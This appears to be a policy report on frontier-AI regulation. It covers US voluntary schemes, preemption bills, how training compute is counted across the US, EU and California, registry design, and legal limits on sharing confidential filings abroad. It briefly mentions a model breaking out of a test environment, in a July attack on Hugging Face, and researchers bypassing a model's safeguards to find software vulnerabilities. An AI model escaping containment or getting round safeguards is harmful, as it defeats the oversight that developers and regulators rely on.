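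A compute-based registry could not use the NSA's decisions in place of a FLOP figure, because no formula converts a score on a hacking test into a number of operations. Other governments could not apply a test they are not allowed to see, and the NSA could change the threshold without telling them. If a model were missing from the American entries, the registry's staff would not know whether it had scored too low, its developer had declined to take part, or its designation was secret.

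Another obstacle is the type of information the government receives. Developers give it access to a model, and testers can learn a lot by using the model, but they cannot tell from its answers how many operations its training took, when the training began or in which country it happened. The order does not include a request for those facts, although the framework might.

If the US government were willing to disclose its decisions, a registry could record in a separate field that a national authority had reviewed the model for cyber risk. This would add useful information to entries for models already identified by their compute.

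### The accord of September 2026

The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In an order the same day, he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. The order did not require developers to report anything new.

As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

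- controls on the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including measures to stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. Trump published the accord on social media, but the companies did not agree to publish their auditors' findings or send them to the government. Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Such a committee could receive the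 reports if companies agreed to send them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

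Participation also varies between the three arrangements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the accord's six companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. A registry that relied on American voluntary schemes would therefore miss different companies depending on which scheme supplied the data.

### Attempts to replace state law

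The administration prefers voluntary measures and opposes the states' compulsory ones. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In December 2025, Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

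After that order, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law, according to Pillsbury (2026). The law concerns algorithmic discrimination, so a victory would not by itself end the filings California requires. The government would have to win a separate case against each frontier law or persuade Congress to override them all.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking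 the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override those three laws.

Brad Carson, who heads ARI, opposed the draft, saying it would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling the override a "non-starter".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, evenly split between the parties, introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the three state laws, but the sponsors changed much else, as the table shows.

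| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk |
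| Length of override | Three years | No end date |

Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year and register with the Under Secretary. A third group, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in this group.

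The commentary describes the registration as the first federal registry of frontier developers. Like New York's registry, it would list companies, not models, and developers would supply much the same details. Companies would not have to announce training runs.

The bill's definition of an incident is wider than the states'. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights would both be reportable, even if nobody was hurt. According to the commentary, loss of control includes any case in which a model breaks out of a test environment, which would cover the July attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could dispute that interpretation.

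The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposal would require frontier companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

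A government can block a training run only if it knows about the run beforehand, so this plan would probably require the advance notice that the FRONTIER Act lacks. According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to their own advantage. That objection has some force against costly testing and waiting periods, which a rich company can bear more easily than a new competitor, but much less against a short notice containing a compute figure and a start date.

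### One federal recipient or none

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, a registry of released models would gain a better American source. One federal office would receive incident reports that now go, or soon will go, to separate state offices. It would also receive unredacted copies of the reports that companies publish with redactions, whereas California lets companies keep the full versions themselves. The Under Secretary could set a common format and require incident reports to name the model.

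The federal filings would also have gaps. A developer that released a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could delay its public report, provided it sent the report to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold, which would reduce the number of covered models, but could not lower it below its original level.

The larger danger is that the override could take effect without the duties meant to replace state law. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. The bill does not delay the override, so if it became law on 1 March 2027, states would have to stop enforcing their incident rules that day. The Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open a federal reporting channel, and large developers would not have to register until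 March 2028.

A court could make such a gap permanent. According to the commentary, nothing in the bill ties the override to the federal duties. If judges struck down the transparency requirements, for example as compelled speech, states would still be unable to enforce their own. The bill provides no money for the Under Secretary's office beyond registration fees. Officials can also decline to enforce a federal duty that remains in law, as they did with the export rule on model weights.

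The override would also limit the rules states could add. It covers disclosures about a model's training that relate to catastrophic risk, so it would probably stop California from requiring notice of training runs or adopting the independent testing during training that Newsom's advisers recommended in November. Laws that apply to businesses generally, like those Bonta's case against OpenAI relies on, would remain in force.

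Congress might instead turn the September accord into law, an option its signatories left open. If it also overrode the state laws and added no duty to report to the government, auditors would report to company boards and a registry would have no compulsory American filings. To avoid this, Congress could override the state laws only while federal reporting duties were operating, so that state law would apply again if a court struck those duties down or the Commerce Department stopped collecting the filings.

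## How each law counts training compute

The US proposal of 2024 and the laws of California, New York and Illinois share a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a developer could exceed it under one text and stay below it under another because each government decides which stages of training count toward the total. The EU's rules are the most detailed and include work, such as generating training data, that the American texts do not mention. A registry that copied compute figures from several countries would mix totals that measure different things.

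### The operative words

BIS's proposal in the Federal Register covered "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The operations could involve integers or floating-point numbers, which can have fractional parts. In a note, BIS told companies to count one multiply-accumulate, the calculation A × B + C, as two operations. Training consists mostly of this calculation, so a company that counted it as one operation would have reported about half the correct total.

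BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and included both pre-training and fine-tuning. It did not say whether pre-training and later fine-tuning counted as one run or two.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act avoids that problem by referring to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The Act's preamble extends the total to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. However, the Act counts only floating-point operations. The European Commission tells providers in its guidelines to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision (the number of bits that store each number). The Commission does not mention integer operations, so a model trained partly with integer arithmetic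 could have a lower total under EU law than under California's. The difference will stay small as long as developers train mainly in floating point.

California's SB 53 threshold is in "integer or floating-point operations", as BIS's was. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. FPF also reads the definition as cumulative. SB 53 has no rule on how to count multiply-accumulates, but BIS described counting each as two operations as an industry convention, so developers probably do that anyway. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gaps.

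### What the Commission includes and leaves out

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for use in training), unless the data are publicly accessible. Providers must also count the compute used for samples they discard, so if a model generates 100 samples and the provider trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

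The provider can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material. A company could therefore lower its compute total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

Providers must also add up the compute used to train models they merge. If a company averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This exceeds the EU's threshold, although neither original model did.

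The Commission excludes compute used for safety tests, research that added only to the staff's knowledge, and failed experiments in generating data. It also excludes the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. Some of these distinctions are narrow. For example, compute used to generate rejected samples counts but compute used in a failed experiment does not, so a company that discarded a whole batch of data would have reason to call the work a failed experiment.

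The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Computing used for | US proposal | EU | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included, perhaps as a separate run | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training models that are later merged | Apparently separate runs | Included | Not mentioned |
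| Training a reward model | Apparently a separate run | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Where California's law has no rule for counting training compute, developers have to choose their own method, so two companies could, in good faith, report totals that are not comparable.

### Two methods of estimation

Providers in the EU may use any sound method, and the Commission describes two. One, introduced earlier, estimates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. Providers count a token each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

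The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A developer that entered such a model's total parameter count could overstate its training compute several times over.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation

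Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training achieves. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. The peak speed must be the one for the numerical precision used in training, because chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits.

Whichever method a provider chooses, it must believe its estimate to be accurate within 30%. It must also document its assumptions.

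### One model, several totals

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 9.6 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning adds 1.5 × 10^25. Generating synthetic data adds 0.8 × 10^25, enough for a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token.

| Rule and reading | Total in FLOP | Threshold | Exceeded? |
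|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, all training as one run | 1.11 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| US proposal, two separate runs | 9.6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| EU, private synthetic data | 1.19 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes |
| EU, public synthetic data | 1.11 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes |
| SB 53, without synthetic data | 1.11 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, with synthetic data | 1.19 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |

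In the EU, it hardly matters whether the training stages are added together or counted separately, because the model passes 10^25 FLOP about a tenth of the way through pre-training. Under the US proposal, it determines whether the company would have had to report the model to BIS. BIS treated "training" and "training run" as one term and listed fine-tuning techniques under it, which favours adding the stages together. But a company could have argued that each stage was a separate process. BIS could have settled this with one sentence in a final rule.

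The example exceeds California's threshold with or without the synthetic data, but a small change would make the result depend on whether they count, which the law doesn't specify. If reinforcement learning took only 0.3 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.07 × 10^26 with them. The company could then plausibly claim that it had no frontier model. But its EU notice, rounded to two significant figures, would give 1.1 × 10^26, and a registry's staff might wrongly conclude that the company had broken California's law.

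The margin of error is another problem. In the original example, the company would report 1.2 × 10^26 to the EU. With an error of 30%, the true figure could be between 8.4 × 10^25 and about 1.6 × 10^26. That is accurate enough to show that the model is above a threshold of 10^25, but not whether it is above 10^26. The 10% tolerance that McKernon and colleagues proposed for national registries would put the lower limit at 1.08 × 10^26, which is above both thresholds.

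### Models built from other models

The rules are hardest to apply when a developer starts from an existing model. In the EU, whether that developer must notify can depend on what another firm has disclosed. Suppose a second company fine-tunes the example model with another 10^25 operations. Under the one-third rule, it would need about 4 × 10^25 to become a provider, so it does not have to notify the Commission. But if the original developer kept its compute secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24, and the second company has to notify.

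The Commission asks companies for the amount of compute that triggered the duty to notify, which for such a company seems to be the compute used for the modification alone. A registry that recorded that figure as the model's full training compute would understate the total by the amount used in the original run.

Under SB 53, the original run counts towards the modified model's total, so the fine-tuned model appears to be a frontier model. The second company is probably not a frontier developer, however, because that term covers someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, set one at 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis.

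#### Distillation

Suppose a developer distils a large model into one with 40 billion parameters. Training the small model on 20 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model. But if the parent generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data for the small model, as in the example above, the developer has to add 8 × 10^24 operations. That raises the small model's total to 1.28 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold.

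Not all lawyers read the guidelines this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets them as attributing the original model's compute to distilled versions. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, which lists the original model's training among the items a provider may leave out. But the interpretation has some support elsewhere in the guidelines, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model. A distilled version might then fall under the original model's notice and not need its own compute total.

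SB 53 does not mention distillation. The small model is far below California's threshold unless a court decides that making it was a "material modification" of the parent.

#### Heavier training after pre-training

Most of a model's ability used to come from pre-training, so counting the compute used in that stage captured most of what mattered. Erben and colleagues report that this is less true now that companies rely more on synthetic data, reinforcement learning and frequent updates. They found it hard to distinguish new models from modified ones, particularly among OpenAI's. Of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information on its training methods or how it divided its compute, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with company employees.

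Updates can push a model over a threshold long after its release. If the company in the example released its model straight after pre-training, at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, it would not have a frontier model under SB 53 until it added the reinforcement learning six months later. The EU's preamble refers only to compute used before deployment, but the Commission expects providers to keep counting throughout the model's life. Under the Commission's approach, the total never falls, and a company that builds a new model from an old model's weights must count the old model's compute too.

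#### Computing at the time of use

None of the three texts counts the computing a model uses to answer questions, however much ability it adds.

Training and use are also hard to separate when a company trains on a model's earlier answers. Suppose a developer sells access to a model and later selects some of its private answers as training data. Under the Commission's rule on synthetic data, the developer would apparently have to count the compute used to generate all the answers it considered, including those it rejected, even though it produced them for customers. The guidelines do not address this case. Self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, raises a similar question because most of the compute goes into playing rather than adjusting the parameters.

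### How many models exceed each threshold

No government has published a count, so the available figures are outside estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that 33 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations. It rated nine of its compute estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. It marked only one figure, for Inflection-2, as directly reported by the developer.

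Two models on that list were above 10^26. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and was fairly confident in that figure. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 was speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets California's threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The Grok-3 estimate contradicts this, and many of the other models on Epoch AI's list were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

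The forecasts for the end of 2026 are higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gave medians of 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. For its median scenario, it assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It counted distinct training runs of publicly known, notable models, so it leaves out models that companies never disclose.

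Growth has not been that steady. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 broke the trend of its predecessors, which would have required 10^27 operations of pre-training. Anthropic recently stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, and often considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this count includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more. By contrast, Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

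Anthropic's statement is better evidence than an estimate from test scores, and it means that most of the company's 2026 models may not count as frontier models under SB 53, including some that Anthropic says "have pushed the frontier of capabilities". A registry with California's threshold could have missed them. The total of 24 models above 10^26 may therefore be too high, though one company's models are not enough to correct it. The figure for models above 10^25 is probably more reliable, since a large developer can now easily afford such a run, but it is still a forecast.

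### Checking a declared figure

Officials can first compare the two methods of estimation. Assuming the Commission's figures of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the example's pre-training would occupy 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about 45 days. Company records showing roughly that much chip use would support its declared parameters and tokens. This is only modest evidence, because both estimates rely on the company's own numbers. The chip-based estimate also depends on utilisation. At 40% instead of 50%, the same chips would have performed only 7.7 × 10^25 operations in that time.

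A cloud provider's bill would give officials an independent count of chip-hours. But the bill could also cover safety tests and abandoned experiments, which the EU excludes, so it would show only the most chip-hours the run could have used. Developers that train in their own data centres have no such bill, so officials would need the machines' usage logs or an inspection.

Outsiders have weaker tools for checking the compute a developer declares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. These estimates could give reason to question a company that has enormous training capacity and declares only small runs, but they cannot confirm the figure for one model. Statements about cost also allow only rough estimates. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet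 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate that its training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, a range that covers almost everything between the EU's threshold and California's.

Estimates from test scores are no more precise. Their average error, the factor of 2.2 mentioned earlier, has a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models.

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) argues that companies know how much compute they used for each model and could publish the figures right away. A published figure could still be wrong, but researchers, competitors and employees would have a specific claim to test. Developers would also have to explain what each figure included so that readers could compare companies' totals.

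California may soon address part of this. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the law's definitions until June 2026, ahead of the first yearly review. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, so it has good reason to recommend a rule on synthetic data and a standard method for calculating training compute.

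### Registering at the lowest threshold

The simplest remedy would be to register every model above 10^25 operations, the lowest general threshold in these laws, and to record the components of its compute separately. A developer would list the operations used for pre-training, for later training, and for generating private synthetic data, along with any compute inherited from earlier or merged models. It would also state how it calculated these figures and their margin of error. Each government could then add up the components its law counts.

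For the example model, the entry would list 9.6 × 10^25, 1.5 × 10^25 and 0.8 × 10^25. An EU official would add all three numbers, while a Californian official would add the first two and could see that the third made no difference. The registry's staff would not have to decide which definition was right. If a government later changed its counting rule, officials could recalculate the old entries without asking the companies for more data.

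Public databases already have some of this structure. The version of Epoch AI's model database listed on DataHub has separate fields for compute used after pre-training, estimation method and hardware utilisation. Developers that follow the EU's guidelines should have records of most of the components, because they need them to calculate the total.

The number of entries would be manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and China's regulator already lists about 2,200 services and applications. A registry entry requires much less work from officials than a safety review, so a registry could cover more than the 10 to 20 most advanced models that Erben and colleagues would prefer thresholds to single out for close regulatory scrutiny.

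Companies may object that the components reveal more than a total does. A competitor who knew a dense model's pre-training compute and parameter count could calculate the number of training tokens by division. The registry can avoid this by recording operations for each stage and leaving out parameters and tokens. A competitor who saw the entry would still learn how heavily a company relied on reinforcement learning, which is a reason to keep the components confidential.

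A low threshold also shortens the time available for advance notice. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete that many in a month, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If the whole site could work efficiently on one run, the run would reach 10^25 operations in about 17 hours. Developers would more likely train several models at once, but even then a run could finish within the two weeks the EU allows for a notice. To learn of such runs in advance, governments would have to require notice before training begins.

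Existing filings do not break training compute into its components. The EU asks for a total and a description of the method, so the AI Office would have to request the breakdown or add it to the notice. The American states don't even collect the total, and their laws do not cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The states would need to lower their thresholds for registration and add a compute field.

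The remedy also would not cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, such as a distilled model trained on public data or one that gains most of its ability from long reasoning at the time of use. To cover those, governments would need a second trigger based on what a model can do, which they would usually learn only after training.

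## Whether confidential filings may be passed to foreign governments or international bodies

Advance notices, risk reports to regulators and most incident reports are confidential, so an authority needs a legal basis to send them abroad. The EU AI Act makes an exception for foreign regulators. US federal law requires a presidential finding before reports under the Defense Production Act can be shared, California law names only recipients inside the United States, and China leaves the decision to its own authorities.

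### Filings under the Defense Production Act

Section 705(d), in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, bars officials from publishing or disclosing information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it "is contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

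BIS's 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have given every filing this protection without companies having to ask. The section makes no exception for allies, but the Act defines national defence to include military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation. If a filing revealed that a model could disable power grids, a president could fairly easily conclude that withholding the information from an ally would harm the national defence.

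Routine sharing is harder to justify. The President must find that secrecy would do harm, which is a stricter test than finding that disclosure would be useful. The text does not specify whether one finding could cover a whole class of filings. A president who wanted to supply a registry might try issuing a standing determination, but the next president could withdraw it.

Sharing within the US government is probably easier. Until 1992 the section had a separate rule for data from the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. With a few exceptions, that rule barred disclosure to the public "or to another Federal agency". Since Congress mentioned other agencies in that rule but not in the general one, BIS could argue that it may show filings to agencies such as the State Department, but this argument does not extend to a foreign ministry.

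The section also does not mention a company's consent. BIS has a consent rule for other reports it collects under the Act, in which arms exporters disclose "offsets", the side benefits they promise to foreign buyers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 701.5 Confidentiality* allows a firm to authorise public disclosure in writing, and allows BIS to use aggregated data in a report to Congress. BIS could write similar rules for AI filings. But aggregating the data would offer limited protection, because with at most 15 companies reporting, an informed reader might guess which one caused a change in the totals.

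### Voluntary submissions and the Trade Secrets Act

Federal officials now learn about new models mainly through voluntary arrangements, and section 705(d) covers only information obtained under section 705. The Trade Secrets Act applies more widely, making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information they learn in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An employee who breaks this law can go to prison for up to a year and must be removed from their job.

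In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. CAISI would therefore need a suitable statute or regulation, or the developer's consent, to share confidential filings with a foreign institute. Signing a memorandum with the institute would not be enough.

Developers have agreed to tell the US government more, but have not clearly agreed to tell other governments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give designated American officials early access to its most advanced models, notify them of significant ways around its safeguards and send them its threat reports before publication. It hoped this cooperation might become the start of a template for global coordination, but did not say that officials could pass the information on.

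### Export controls and the June 2026 directive

Export controls can restrict what a company shows a foreigner even inside the United States. According to Lawfare, the regulations cover intangible "technology" as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The regulations define "foreign person" to include foreign governments and international organisations.

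A developer's name, compute total and training dates are very unlikely to count as controlled technology, because nobody could build a model from them. Detailed training methods might count, as might test results that explained how to make a weapon. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed 4E091, the export classification for model weights, in November 2026. But five months earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict a particular company's models overnight without using that classification.

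#### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the instruction the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

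Anthropic says the directive stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could find the same ones. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

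The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter took effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said that, unlike a licence application, it had not needed review by other departments.

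Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department relaxed the controls by allowing listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A letter of 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026), and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

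#### Was access an export?

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. The department had cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. It also had to treat access to a chatbot as a "release" of technology, although users see only its answers, not the weights or source code. BIS had written in 2016 that potential access to technology is not necessarily a release.

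The government's best reply is that a foreign company can collect a huge number of answers and use them to train a competing model. But the regulations' deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June disputed the department's authority, but the department lifted the controls a week later without settling the question.

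The directive restricted use of the models and did not mention filings, but it would have affected foreign regulators. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it. While the directive was in force, Anthropic would apparently have needed an American licence to comply, or to let foreign officials test whether a registry entry described a model accurately.

Other developers could face similar restrictions. S&P Global reports that Kessler warned that BIS has ways to restrict the spread of a model if its developer stays out of the voluntary review process. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such decisions would affect a registry less if it needed only a few facts about each model than if its staff had to test the models themselves.

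### The EU's exception for foreign regulators

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. This protection covers trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*), as well as public and national security interests (European Commission, *Recital 167*).

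Paragraph 5, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have concluded a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The paragraph does not require the company's consent.

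South Korea's science ministry would fit this description well, because it receives risk reports under a binding law. CAISI might not, because it tests models under voluntary agreements and does not regulate anyone. California's Cal OES receives compulsory filings, but the Commission would have to decide whether a state office counts as an authority of a third country. BIS is a regulator, but it no longer runs a reporting system for AI developers, so it would have little to offer in exchange. The Commission therefore has no obvious American partner, although many of the leading developers are American.

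The necessity requirement could also limit the exchange. The Commission could easily justify sending a notice to another regulator that supervises the same model, but it would have more trouble justifying a standing arrangement to send every notice to every participating country.

#### Would an international body qualify?

On the plain wording, it would not, because the staff of an international registry would not be an authority of any country. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted eight years before the AI Act, sets rules for transfers to "a third country or an international organisation", so EU legislators can name international bodies when they want to include them.

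The reference to multilateral arrangements offers a way around this. Several national regulators could agree on the same confidentiality terms and exchange notices directly, while an international secretariat maintained the form and the software. If the regulators encrypted the notices so that the secretariat could not read them, the Commission could argue that it was disclosing them only to the other regulators. But if the secretariat had to read and compare entries, the EU would face less legal risk if it amended Article 78 first.

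The Commission could also send an international body anything that is not confidential, but companies might claim that compute figures are confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies can claim trade-secret protection with little evidence and that the Act has no built-in process for resolving disputes over these claims. Such a dispute would matter little for an exchange under paragraph 5, which covers confidential information, but the Commission would have to show that a figure was not confidential before sending it to an international body.

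### California's list of recipients

According to the text of SB 53 in Counsel Stack, the California Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or employees' reports. Officials can therefore refuse to give these documents to a journalist or a competitor. The exemption does not settle whether officials may choose to share them with another government.

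A separate clause lets the Attorney General or Cal OES send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. When doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not mention foreign governments or international bodies. California could argue that it permits some transfers without forbidding others, but a court might well conclude that the legislature would not have listed four recipients if officials could send the reports to others.

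Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. If a Californian company's model damaged a hospital network in France, Cal OES could send the report to a federal agency, which would decide whether it could tell the French government. Otherwise, the French government would have to rely on the EU's own incident reports or ask the company.

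#### The constitutional limits

California could amend the clause, but the US Constitution would still limit its dealings with other countries. A state may not make a treaty, and it needs Congress's consent to enter into an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), which concerned an agreement between states, the Supreme Court limited the consent requirement to agreements that could increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government.

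California's carbon market is an encouraging example of a state cooperating with a foreign government. California linked its market with Quebec's, so companies could use permits from either. President Trump's first administration sued, and in 2020 a federal judge in California upheld the arrangement. An agreement to exchange incident reports would commit California to less than the carbon market agreement did.

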